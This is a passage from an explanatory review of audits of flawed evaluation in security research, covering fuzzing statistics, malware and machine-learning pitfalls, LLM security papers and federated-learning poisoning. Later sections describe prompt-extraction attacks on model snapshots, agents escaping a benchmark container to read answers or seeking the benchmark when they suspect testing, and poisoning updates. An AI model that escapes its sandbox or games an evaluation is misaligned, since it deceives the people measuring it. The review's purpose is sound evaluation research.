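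They defined a real-world experiment as one involving a significant number of computers in active use by people other than the authors. Of the 20 papers on malware detection, 10 measured false alarms in such an experiment, and 7 measured how much malware the detector caught. But in 5 of those 7, the authors had recorded the malware's network traffic in a laboratory and mixed it into traffic from a real network. Malware in a laboratory has a different network connection from malware on a victim's computer, and usually no user at the keyboard. A detector may therefore succeed by recognising signs of the laboratory, much as Drebin partly recognised signs of the app store. Only 2 of the 20 papers reported using sensors on large networks to look for malware without this mixing.

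Papers at the leading conferences did no better on this point. Six of them were detection papers, of which four included a real-world test of how much malware the detector caught, and all four used mixed traffic. Overall, these conferences' papers broke the most important rules about as often as the other papers did.

These figures are the most direct evidence in any of the audits that researchers test defences mainly in the laboratory. They don't measure exactly the pitfall that Arp and colleagues later defined, which applies only if a paper also doesn't mention the practical limits of its test. The papers also covered few malware families. The median was eight, and five papers covered only one. In eight papers, the malicious behaviour came from samples that the authors controlled, sometimes with servers whose communication may have been unrealistically regular.

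Rossow and colleagues then checked whether the problems on their list occur in the kind of data many of the papers used. They examined 44,958 samples submitted to a public malware analysis service in January 2011. Between 3% and 33% of these were probably legitimate software. By one antivirus company's labels, a tenth of the malware families accounted for almost 80% of the samples. When the researchers ran 10,670 of the samples, only 40% showed any network activity, and some of those contacted servers that security organisations had taken over. More than a third of the active families sent out details of the laboratory, such as its network address or the Windows user name, which a detector could learn to recognise.

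So the hazards were real, but these experiments do not show how much any published result would change without them, or whether it would get better or worse. If a collection of "malware" contains a harmless program, a good detector will correctly ignore it but be scored as having missed malware. A test in which a few families dominate can instead inflate scores, because a detector that recognises only those families will do well.

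### Fuzzing and the role of chance

Fuzzing finds bugs by feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes and other faults. It is closer to offensive work than the research in the other two audits, because an attacker may be able to exploit some of the bugs. In *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) identified 289 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 at seven leading security and software engineering conferences, and read a random 150 of them.

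A fuzzer's success depends heavily on luck. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) reports that the number of distinct bugs found by one popular fuzzer ranged from 1 to 13 across 20 independent 23-hour runs on the same program. Anyone who runs two equally good fuzzers only once each may therefore conclude that one is far better. Klees and colleagues recommended repeated runs and statistical tests in guidelines published in 2018, but Schloegel and colleagues found that 63% of the papers they examined used no statistical test, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, and 55% included at least one experiment with fewer than ten runs.

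With very few runs, even a correct test may be useless. The test that fuzzing researchers normally use, the Mann-Whitney U test, considers only how the results rank. Suppose three runs of one fuzzer reach 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 places in a program's code, and three runs of another reach 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The second fuzzer is plainly better. But there are 20 ways to divide six ranks between two groups of three, and in two of them one group beats the other completely. If the fuzzers were equally good, the probability of such a clean separation would be:

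2 / 20 = 10%

Researchers usually accept a difference as real only if this probability is below 5%, so three runs each are never enough. With five runs each, the probability falls to 2/252, or 0.8%, and the test can detect a difference, but only if the two sets of results barely overlap. Of the 150 papers, 22 used this test with five runs or fewer.

### Vulnerabilities that nobody needed to fix

Fuzzing researchers often cite the number of CVEs, which are entries in a public register of vulnerabilities, as evidence that their work has practical importance. Fifty-nine of the papers claimed 662 CVEs between them. Schloegel and colleagues looked up 339 of these, from 35 papers chosen at random. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 145 (43%) and ignored 69. Another 37 were invalid, for instance because they duplicated an earlier entry or the developers did not regard the behaviour as a bug. The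 details of the remaining 88 were not yet public. Among the cases with a known outcome, developers had fixed or acknowledged 58%.

In 14 of the ignored cases, the developers had abandoned the program years earlier or hardly anyone used it. Developers also often ignored memory leaks in tools such as assemblers, apparently because these tools run only briefly and outside attackers cannot reach them. The fuzzers had found faults in real software, but the authors counted them as vulnerabilities although there was no plausible attacker. This overstates the danger, an error usually associated with attack papers. Invalid entries also alarm users, make developers less willing to read the next fuzzing researcher's report, and lead reviewers to expect similar numbers from later papers.

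### Eight attempts at reproduction

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight of the papers, and could not fully confirm any paper's claims. The largest discrepancy concerned FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for the part of a web browser that compiles JavaScript. Its developers had reported that it reached 16% to 33% more code than a rival in three browser engines, but in the reproduction it reached 2% to 12% less. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of the rival, but FuzzJIT's developers did not reply to them.

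The FishFuzz paper measured how much code each fuzzer reached on copies of the test programs that contained extra code. Exploring that extra code was useful only to FishFuzz. On one program, FishFuzz reached 8.44% more code than its competitor when the extra code was present, but only 1.69% more on a standard copy.

The fuzzer DARWIN, presented in an award-winning paper, uses an evolutionary method to choose how to change inputs. It still ranked above its competitors in the repeated evaluation, but it had the best typical result on only 4 of 18 programs, compared with 15 of 19 in the original paper. When Schloegel and colleagues replaced the evolutionary method with random choice, they found no statistically significant difference. DARWIN may well have been a good fuzzer, but the experiment gave no evidence that the evolutionary method was the reason.

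MemLock looks for inputs that make a program run out of memory. On one test program, it produced the claimed crashes only after its authors lowered the program's memory limit, a change they did not mention in the paper. Those crashes depended on a laboratory condition, since a user with the normal limit would not have seen them.

These failures don't show how often fuzzing research fails, because Schloegel and colleagues chose the eight papers after something about the evaluations caught their attention. They also warn that their reproductions may contain errors. They contacted all eight groups of authors, and five replied. One said that its fuzzer, EcoFuzz, had a different goal from the one the reproduction measured.

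The repeats also show that an official check of a paper's code may guarantee little. At some conferences, independent reviewers test the code and award badges. MemLock, FuzzJIT and FishFuzz all had badges for usable code, which certify that the code runs but not that it produces the published numbers. USENIX Security and CCS, two of the leading security conferences, also offer to reproduce the results, but only 16 of 57 eligible fuzzing papers had passed that check.

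### What auditors can learn from reading

Auditors can reliably establish what a paper leaves out, such as a measure of variation. They cannot tell whether the authors calculated one and cut it for lack of space, or see mistakes that the authors never described. For example, MemLock's lowered memory limit was visible in the published code but not in the paper, so an auditor who read only the paper would have missed it.

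The two readers in van der Kouwe and colleagues' audit agreed closely, which shows that they could apply the list consistently, but not that it contains the right flaws. The team named the 50 papers and explained how it had judged each flaw, but did not reveal which papers had which flaws because it did not want to shame individuals. Outsiders who doubt a verdict would have to audit the papers again.

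How far an audit's results apply beyond its sample depends on how the auditors chose the papers. Schloegel and colleagues drew their 150 papers at random from 289, so their figure of 63% without a statistical test should be within about five percentage points of the true share for all 289. Rossow and colleagues chose their papers from lesser venues arbitrarily, which rules out such a calculation. Van der Kouwe and colleagues covered every eligible paper from the two years they studied, but the 16 papers from 2010 are too few to reveal a moderate change in most individual flaws. For example, the share of papers that failed to evaluate a likely slowdown fell from 8 of 16 to 8 of 34, but even that drop was not statistically significant. The popular topics also changed between the two years, which changed the flaws that could occur.

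All three groups read only published papers. Reviewers may have rejected the worst evaluations, in which case the field's work as a whole is worse than the audited papers. But van der Kouwe and colleagues also note that a subtle flaw may help a paper get accepted by making its results look better.

The number of flaws in a paper is also a poor guide to how wrong its results are, because a missing software version counts as much as a missing baseline in the average of 5.0 flaws per paper. The most common flaw in van der Kouwe and colleagues' audit was not reporting any variation, and they expect its effect to be fairly mild where the experiment was otherwise sound. Mistaking throughput loss for overhead was about half as common, but probably understated the defence's overhead every time. Someone has to correct a flaw and rerun the experiment to learn how much it matters, as Schloegel and colleagues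 did with FishFuzz and as auditors of machine-learning papers have done for several pitfalls.

### Signs of improvement

Nobody appears to have repeated any of these audits on newer papers with the same list of flaws, so there is no direct measure of progress since they appeared. The only statistically significant change within van der Kouwe and colleagues' audit was an improvement, with every paper evaluating all its claimed contributions by 2015. Fuzzing researchers have followed the 2018 guidelines unevenly. More than half of the fuzzing papers included a run of the recommended 24 hours, but only 37% used a statistical test.

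Many of the remaining flaws would be easy to fix. Van der Kouwe and colleagues estimated that a few simple rules, such as reporting variation and fully loading the processor, would have raised the number of papers without high-impact flaws from 8 to 22 and cut the average number of flaws by almost two thirds. They suspect that authors neglect such things because careful evaluation brings them little benefit, and they want conferences to agree on a checklist and make authors correct flaws before publication. Leading security conferences repeatedly rejected their audit before a European one accepted it, with "flaws" in place of "crimes" in the title, according to *Benchmarking Crimes*, a page by VUSec, the Amsterdam research group to which several of the auditors belong. The group has since combined the lists from the malware and benchmarking audits in *Threats to Validity and Relevance in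 Security Research*, where it admits making several of the mistakes itself.

More recent but patchy evidence suggests that the problems persist. Botacin (2023), in the talk *Why Is Our Security Research Failing?*, said that malware research had a "reproducibility crisis", partly because confidentiality agreements keep datasets private and partly because the servers that malware depends on can disappear at any time. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) extends the advice on fuzzing to tools for the programming language Rust, and recommends publishing the exact version of every component. The paper is evidence that the guidelines are spreading, but it doesn't show that most researchers follow them. According to *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*, researchers also still have no principled way to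 decide how many runs a fuzzing experiment needs.

The closest thing to a new audit is *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026), which covers 83 papers from 2014 to 2024 on microarchitectural side-channel attacks. In these attacks, an attacker infers secrets from traces that a computation leaves in the processor, such as small differences in timing. The audit checked each paper for 19 flaws, counting a flaw as partial if the paper gave the necessary information incompletely or unclearly. It found at least one full flaw in 77 papers (93%) and an average of 5.72 full or partial flaws per paper. These figures are not evidence of a decline since 2015, because the list of flaws and the field are both different. The 19 flaws cover benchmark omissions, improper comparisons and missing information, so the total does not show how many attacks required powers that a real attacker would lack.

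## Audits of machine-learning security papers and tests of the flaws they found

The auditors of systems-security papers checked little about the attackers those papers assumed, and only Rossow and colleagues looked closely at tests outside the laboratory. Arp and colleagues included both subjects in their audit of security papers that use machine learning. They also reran several published methods to measure how much a pitfall can change a result. USENIX Security published the full paper in 2022. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) is a shortened version that repeats the same counts, with no new audit of later papers.

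### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

The auditors looked through ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and chose 30 in which machine learning was prominent. The ten pitfalls they checked for cover every stage from collecting the data to running the finished system. The table shows how many papers had each pitfall throughout their experiments.

| Pitfall | Meaning | Papers (of 30) |
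|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data does not represent what the system would meet in use | 18 |
| Data snooping | The model learns from information that would not be available in practice | 17 |
| Lab-only evaluation | All tests take place in a laboratory, and the paper does not discuss practical limits | 14 |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The reported figures hide something important, such as too many false alarms | 10 |
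| Spurious correlations | The model relies on patterns that have nothing to do with the security problem | 6 |
| Inappropriate baseline | The paper compares the method with too few others, or with none | 6 |
| Inappropriate threat model | The paper ignores attacks on the learning system | 5 |
| Label inaccuracy | Some examples have wrong or unstable labels | 3 |
| Biased parameter selection | The researchers tuned the system's settings on the test data | 3 |
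| Base-rate fallacy | The paper ignores how rare the malicious cases are | 3 |

The table leaves out milder cases, such as papers whose authors had partly dealt with the problem. With those included, sampling bias appeared in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Lab-only evaluation, inappropriate performance measures and inappropriate threat models each appeared in more than half. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and authors discussed only 22% of the instances in their papers.

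Two reviewers from a team of six judged each paper independently, and a third helped to settle disputes. They measured their agreement before these discussions with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement between the reviewers and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. The team's alpha was 0.832, so its members disagreed about a sixth as much as they would have by chance. They revised their criteria twice during the audit and then redid the earlier reviews. Outsiders who had only the written definitions might agree less.

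The auditors picked the 30 papers as representative examples and concede that the selection has some bias. The 47% figure for lab-only evaluation (14 of 30) therefore describes these papers and provides no basis for calculating a margin of error for the whole field. Reviewers also gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, which would make the counts too low.

### Who counts as an inappropriate attacker?

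The five papers with an inappropriate threat model are evidence of overstated protection, because Arp and colleagues use that term for papers that consider too weak an attacker or none at all.

The sample reveals little about attacks on machine learning models, because the auditors chose papers that apply machine learning to a security problem, mostly to detect or analyse something. Four of the 30 papers present website-fingerprinting attacks, but in those the eavesdropper uses a model to attack someone's encrypted traffic. The count of lab-only evaluations therefore mostly concerns defences, and is little evidence of how often people test attacks on models only in a laboratory.

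Lab-only evaluation and failure to model an attacker also need different remedies. In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, a commentary on the audit, Biggio (2024) points out that data collected in the past cannot properly represent attacks on a newly built system, so researchers have to simulate those attacks against the system itself. A field test could therefore fix the lab-only evaluation without improving the threat model.

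Some researchers can test an attack only in the laboratory, because trying it on a working system may harm its users. Arp and colleagues accept simulation in such cases, so their count of lab-only evaluations is partly a count of papers that don't discuss the limits of simulation.

### What the audited authors thought

The auditors wrote to 135 authors of the 30 papers and received 49 replies, which covered 13 of the papers. All who replied accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and they named 2.77 on average. Agreement that a pitfall was frequent in security papers generally was highest for lab-only evaluation, at 92%, compared with 77% for the base-rate fallacy and 69% for sampling bias. They also thought lab-only evaluation was harder to avoid than pitfalls such as a badly chosen performance measure.

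Arp and colleagues present these as percentages of authors but don't give the number of answers behind them. The percentages probably do count people, rather than papers with their authors' answers combined. The figures of 92% and 77% fit both 12 and 10 of 13 papers and 44 and 37 of 48 people, which is possible if one person skipped the questions. But the figure for another question, 44%, fits 21 of 48 people and no whole number out of 13 papers. Several of these people may have worked on the same paper, and authors who answer a survey about pitfalls may worry about them more than those who don't. The survey shows that many people who do this work recognise the criticism, but it doesn't measure how common lab-only evaluation is.

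### Shortcuts in the data

To measure how much pitfalls can change results, the auditors ran experiments in four areas of security in which they had published research. One was the Android experiment described earlier, in which Drebin missed more malware when all the apps came from the same store. A second detector, Opseqs, lost even more recall than Drebin, falling from 0.883 to 0.734.

Researchers can easily create this problem without noticing. AndroZoo is a public collection of more than 11 million apps from many app stores. About 80% of the apps in a random sample come from Google's store, but about 70% of the apps that ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples harmless and malicious apps separately will therefore get two groups that differ in origin as well as behaviour.

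VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. Arp and colleagues trained it on 39,757 short pieces of code, about a quarter of them labeled as vulnerable. They then gave the same task to a support vector machine, a much simpler model that looked only at which short sequences of symbols appeared in the code. When both models wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless pieces, the support vector machine found 96.3% of the vulnerable ones and VulDeePecker found 81.8%. The support vector machine also had about 18 times fewer parameters.

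This is good evidence that doing well on the dataset did not require a network that could follow the order of a program's instructions. The auditors go further and conclude that VulDeePecker relied on accidental patterns in the data. For instance, they found that 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in code without vulnerabilities. (A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory, and writing past its end is a common vulnerability.) An analysis of the network's decisions also showed that it gave much weight to brackets, commas and the placeholders that stood for numbers. But VulDeePecker replaces every number with a placeholder before the network sees the code, so the network could not have seen that a buffer's size was 32. The evidence for this particular shortcut is therefore weaker than the evidence from the comparison with the simple method.

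Whether a program writes past the end of a buffer depends on the buffer's size and the length of the data. Once placeholders have replaced both numbers and VulDeePecker has cut the code to 50 symbols, it may be impossible for anyone to tell whether the vulnerability is there.

In another experiment, Arp and colleagues tested two programs that identify who wrote a piece of code from its style. Such programs can threaten the privacy of programmers who want to stay anonymous, so exaggerating their accuracy makes that threat look greater than it is. Earlier researchers had tested both on entries to Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Arp and colleagues used 1,632 files by 204 contestants and noticed that most contestants pasted the same personal template into every entry, including code that the entry never used. When they removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of both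 programs fell by 48%. After they also removed it from the training files and retrained the programs, accuracy was only 6% and 7% lower than at the start.

The first drop shows how heavily the published versions relied on the templates. The second result better indicates the danger, because someone who wanted to identify programmers could also retrain the methods. The methods could still recognise most authors in this dataset by other features, so correcting the flaw weakened the published claim without overturning it. The test was still a closed world of 204 contestants, all solving the same eight problems.

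The last experiment is the only one of the four that Arp and colleagues connect with lab-only evaluation. Kitsune detects intrusions with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input and do so badly when the input is unlike anything in their training data. It computes 115 features for each network packet, passes them through twelve autoencoders, and combines the results in another. The auditors compared it with a rule that uses only the number of packets in a ten-second window. Let Q₁ and Q₃ be the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the windows fall in clean traffic. The rule raises an alarm when the number is outside this range:

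from Q₁ − 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The recording used in the test contained two hours of traffic from three computers and nine smart devices, with a simulated infection by Mirai, a program that takes over such devices. The rule did well because the volume of traffic changed sharply when the attack began after 74 minutes, and all the harmless traffic seemed to stop. A real infection would probably make up a tiny part of a network's traffic. The auditors argue that success on this recording could not justify such a complicated detector. They don't claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network or that Kitsune is useless there.

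These experiments show that a pitfall can account for a large part of a published result, but four cases from the auditors' own fields can't show how large the effect usually is. None of the four tested the threat-model pitfall, which would have required attacking a published system and seeing how much of its protection remained.

### Training on data from the future

The Android experiment did not account for when the apps appeared, which probably made even the lower figure for Drebin too high. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) had already measured this effect in *TESSERACT*. They tested Drebin and another detector, MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of which were malicious.

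Researchers often test malware detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle all the apps, divide them into ten groups, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until every group has served as the test. Shuffling mixes apps from different years, so the detector may train on a malicious app written in 2016 and then be tested on a close relative from 2015. A detector in a real app store can train only on malware that already exists when it checks an app.

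Pendlebury and colleagues report results as an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1. These are the scores when 10% of the apps were malicious in both training and testing:

| Training and test data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
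| Training on later apps and testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014 and testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row follows the order in which a store would receive the apps. In the third row, the detectors can benefit from a shortcut much like the one in the app-store experiment. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, an app that uses a recently introduced Android function is probably harmless, so a detector can learn to distinguish the apps by age.

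The proportion of malware also matters. MaMaDroid's developers had reported scores of up to 0.99, in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues obtained 0.97 with cross-validation and 90% malware. More surprisingly, when they trained on 2014 and tested on later years but kept 90% malware in both sets, MaMaDroid still scored 0.96 and Drebin scored 0.94. Those scores look excellent until one works out what a useless detector would get. A program that flags every app has a recall of 1 and, in this test, a precision of 0.9:

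F1 = 2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.95

A program that labels every sample as malware gets an F1 score of 0.18 when 10% of the test samples are malware, and 0.95 when 90% are. A researcher could therefore train a detector on older samples, test it on newer ones, and report an F1 score of 0.94, even though the detector is no better by that measure than labeling everything as malware.

The realistic scores rest on the assumption that nobody retrains the detector for two years after training it on apps from 2014, whereas an app store would presumably retrain it. Retraining might help, but the extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that detectors may perform unevenly over time even with retraining. The 10% figure is also an estimate. The sources that Pendlebury and colleagues consulted put malware at between 6% and 18.8% of Android apps.

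Nobody attacked Drebin or MaMaDroid in these tests, so the lower scores don't measure how well the detectors would withstand an adaptive attacker. Biggio says security data ages quickly because systems change, for instance when Android gets an update, and because attackers keep trying to evade the detectors in use. A test on later apps captures both kinds of change together. It is harder for a detector than a shuffled test, but easier than an attack by someone who has studied that detector.

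Arp and colleagues, three of whom had worked on *TESSERACT*, included it among the 30 papers they audited. *TESSERACT* is about avoiding biased tests, but it had at least three pitfalls, as did every other paper in the audit.

### Nine pitfalls for language models

By 2023, many security researchers had turned to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) audited 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 in which such models were essential to the research. The team, which included Arp and others from the earlier audit, aimed to include every paper that met its criteria at four security and four software engineering conferences. About half of the papers were about the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used them for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities. This sample therefore includes far more research on attacking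 models than the earlier one did.

Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, fully or in part, and authors discussed the pitfall in only 15.7% of cases. The table shows the five most common pitfalls.

| Pitfall | Present throughout | Partly or probably present | Discussed by the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity: readers cannot tell exactly which model the researchers used | 53 | 9 | 0 |
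| Data leakage: the model may have seen the test data in training | 15 | 32 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy: the paper extends results from some models to others without testing them | 14 | 20 | 5 |
| Context truncation: inputs are too long for the model, which sees only part of them | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity: the instructions to the model are too vague, or the same for every model | 13 | 10 | 5 |

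The other four are training on web data that an attacker could have poisoned, trusting labels written by a language model, relying on spurious correlations, and training on text generated by language models. Lab-only evaluation is not among the nine, so we can't tell from the audit whether it has become less common since the earlier papers. The audit also has no general category for threat models. The closest is the one about poisoned web data, which was fully present in three papers and probably present in 17. It again concerns researchers who overlook an attacker.

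Two reviewers judged each paper independently. Their average agreement was 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled most differences by discussion and took 25 of the 648 decisions to a larger group. The verdicts are therefore more open to dispute than they appear from the final counts, especially where a reviewer had to decide whether a pitfall was "likely".

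### Results from a substitute model

The surrogate fallacy is the flaw most directly relevant to exaggerated claims of danger. Researchers commit it if, for example, they break a small, freely available language model and claim that their attack also threatens much larger commercial models, without trying it on them. Researchers who carry out a transfer attack do try it on the real target.

Evertz and colleagues found the fallacy in 34 papers. They judged it present throughout 14, partly present in 19, and likely present in one. They required an explicit claim about other models, but counted sweeping statements, such as "LLMs cannot decipher" one kind of disguised code, as partial cases. Such a statement may be careless wording in a paper whose experiments are sound.

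The audit doesn't divide the 34 papers into attacks and defences. This matters because an attack paper with this pitfall may exaggerate the danger to models that nobody tested, while a defence paper may exaggerate the protection. The number also doesn't measure how many of the claims were false, since an attack on a small model may well work on a larger one.

A related problem is that some papers don't identify exactly which model they tested, and companies often change a model without renaming it. The auditors were strict, and counted a paper as having this pitfall if it omitted any detail needed to identify the model, such as the snapshot (one fixed version of the model) or the numerical precision at which it ran. Of the 72 papers, 53 omitted at least one such detail for all their models, and nine did so for some of them.

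To see how much the missing detail matters, Evertz and colleagues repeated part of an experiment on detecting hateful posts. The original paper had named its model only as "GPT-4", and they tried three versions with similar names. Recall was 82% with one, 62% with GPT-4.1 and 41% with the third, which they list under GPT-4 Turbo in a later table. The comparison is therefore partly between different models, and it overstates how much a single model changes from one snapshot to the next. It still shows that the name "GPT-4" is too vague for readers to repeat the experiment.

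They also measured how the model version affects an attack's success rate. They gave each model a secret key with instructions not to reveal it, then tried to extract the key with 16 kinds of attack, in about 1,000 attempts per version. The success rates were 4.6% and 16.1% against two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 9.6% and 8.1% against two snapshots of GPT-4, and 1.0%, 0.1% and 0.2% against three snapshots of GPT-4o. The last two GPT-4o rates differ by only about one success, which could easily be chance.

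Precision made a larger difference for some models that anyone can download. To save memory, people often quantize a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits. Attacks on one 2-bit version of CodeLlama succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 18% at full precision. Evertz and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that models with very few bits are more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded in 14% of attempts on one 8-bit version of CodeLlama and 63% on another, and attacks on one version of Llama 2 succeeded less often at 2 bits (1.6%) than at full precision (6.1%).

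All these models are now old, and the success rates don't show how vulnerable current products are. But to judge how dangerous an attack is, readers need to know which version it worked on. A researcher who tested the more vulnerable snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo would have reported more than three times the success rate of someone who tested the other, and both could have given the model the same name.

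### Leaked answers and missing code

Data leakage is a form of data snooping that is harder to check for, because companies seldom disclose what they trained a language model on. To measure its effect, Evertz and colleagues trained the model CodeT5+ to find vulnerabilities in three public datasets, then repeated the training with part of the test data added. Adding 20% of the test data raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score rose almost linearly as they added more.

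They then looked for leakage in models already in use. They took 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 functions from one of the datasets, PrimeVul, gave seven models the first half of each, and asked for the rest. None of the models reproduced any item, even approximately. Training one of them further to encourage recitation did not help. This surprised the researchers because PrimeVul draws on some of the best-known open-source projects.

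The probe of PrimeVul found no sign of leakage, which casts some doubt on Evertz and colleagues' own count of papers with data leakage. They classed 27 of those 47 papers as only likely to have it, typically because the test data had been public before the model's training ended, and PrimeVul was a plausible case of the same kind. Still, a model might benefit from having seen code it can't recite, and Evertz and colleagues don't rule leakage out. The safest remedy they recommend is to test on data that appeared after training ended.

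Another experiment measured how often vulnerable code is too long for a model's input. Of the 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities, eight used at least one model limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). In the three public datasets, 18,907 of 37,409 vulnerable functions, about half, were longer than that. If the faulty line is in the part that the researchers cut off, the model can't find the vulnerability, and a correct answer must come from something else in the code. The experiment doesn't show how often the faulty line was cut off, because it may also be near the beginning of the function.

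In the last experiment, the auditors trained a small model on code generated by its predecessor and repeated this for ten generations. The output became steadily stranger, as measured with the original model. This procedure is much harsher than the pitfall as the audit defined it, which covered any use of model-generated data to train a model. The experiment confirms that the degradation can happen with code, but it gives no reason to think that one round of training on partly model-generated data would do comparable harm.

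### When the tested system can attack the test

Researchers now also evaluate AI agents, language models that can run programs and take many steps towards a goal on their own. A security benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities in a collection of programs. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that such benchmarks need protection from the agents they test.

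They illustrate the problem with an invented benchmark, BrokenBench. An agent works inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, and must find a vulnerability in each of several programs. The correct answers are stored elsewhere on the same machine. The agent escapes through a weakness in the container, reads the answers, and gets a perfect score. In most fields this would only invalidate the test, but here the escape also demonstrates some of the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. The score is still not a reliable measure of how well the agent finds vulnerabilities in the programs.

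Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents could exploit every task in some well-known benchmarks, including the programming benchmark SWE-bench. They also describe agents that, after a long online search for an obscure fact, began to suspect they were being tested and searched for the benchmark itself. These examples show that agents can cheat on benchmarks, although some of the agents in the audit were told to cheat. They don't show how much cheating has inflated published scores.

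Benchmarks also become outdated, much as malware detectors do. Cybench has 40 security challenges and CyberGym has 1,507 known vulnerabilities. As people publish fixes and explanations, later models learn from them, and scores can rise without the models getting better at finding new vulnerabilities. The benchmark also contains none of the kinds of vulnerability that have appeared since it was made. Two of the older pitfalls therefore occur together, because the model has seen the answers and the test no longer represents the problem.

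Code that agents write while they work can also make benchmark scores wrong. In another version of the BrokenBench example, an agent writes a tool to test a program, and the tool crashes because of its own bug. The agent attributes the crash to the program, and the benchmark awards a point because it checks only for a crash. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so Abdelnabi and colleagues want researchers to repeat each test and report the worst results and the variation as well as the average. Fuzzing researchers have received much the same advice since 2018.

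Abdelnabi and colleagues' other proposals treat the agent as an adaptive attacker on the benchmark. Researchers could keep the answers on a separate, better-protected system and plant hidden random values that no honest solver would have reason to read. If one turned up in an agent's output, they would know not to trust its score. They could also pay for an agent to try to break the benchmark, and treat the benchmark as secure enough if the agent failed after spending, say, $10,000. Abdelnabi and colleagues admit that this would not guarantee security.

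Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest replacing benchmark tasks regularly to keep them current, as statisticians update the basket of goods in a price index. Testing agents on live systems would be more realistic still, but it could damage those systems, and researchers could not easily compare results from different months. They therefore favour mixing stable tasks, which allow comparison over time, with tasks based on recently disclosed vulnerabilities.

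## Attack experiments repeated with less generous assumptions

When Arp and colleagues reran published detectors, they corrected the data but did not add an attacker. Other researchers have repeated a well-known kind of attack after replacing an assumption that made it easy, such as how many devices the attacker controls or how recent the attacker's copy of the model is. If the attack then fails, its earlier success depended on that assumption. But the new result is a better guide to the danger only if the new assumption is more realistic, which requires separate evidence.

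### Poisoning a model that millions of phones train

Federated learning lets many devices train one model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each device trains it further on its own data and sends back an update, the change in the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model. Google uses the method to predict the next word in its phone keyboard, Gboard. Because the server never receives the data, harmful updates from a device under an attacker's control are hard to detect.

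*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) studies poisoning meant to make the model worse for everybody. Earlier papers on these attacks and on defences against them usually assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue for much lower limits, which depend on the method. In data poisoning, the attacker only changes the data on a device, for example by mislabelling it, and the device's own software computes the update. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and writes the update directly, which can do more damage per device but is harder to arrange.

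For a service with 100 million users, the assumptions translate into these numbers:

| Assumption | Share of devices | Number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers | 20% to 50% | 20 million to 50 million |
| Proposed limit for data poisoning | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Proposed limit for model poisoning | 0.01% | 10,000 |

The earlier experiments were also small. They had 50 to 100 participants, all of whom took part in every round, which resembles a group of banks more than a phone app. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 devices and chose 25 or 50 of them for each round. They changed more than one assumption but did not weaken the attack itself. Their new attacks did more damage than the published ones, and they let the attacker know how the server combined the updates. In their model-poisoning attack, a compromised device runs training in reverse to increase the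 model's errors, then scales the update to do as much harm as it can without the server's defence blocking it.

They first tested a server that simply averages whatever it receives. The table shows the accuracy they report, in per cent:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning by 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
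| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

They call this "highly robust", which is fair compared with earlier claims that one compromised device could stop the training from working at all. But model poisoning still lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on one task and nine on another. Elsewhere they argue that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a company, because it could give a competitor an advantage and the cause might go unnoticed. The figures for handwriting are also inconsistent, since a later passage puts the loss at about two points for model poisoning and five for data poisoning, reversing the order of the earlier figures.

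### How much protection comes from sampling

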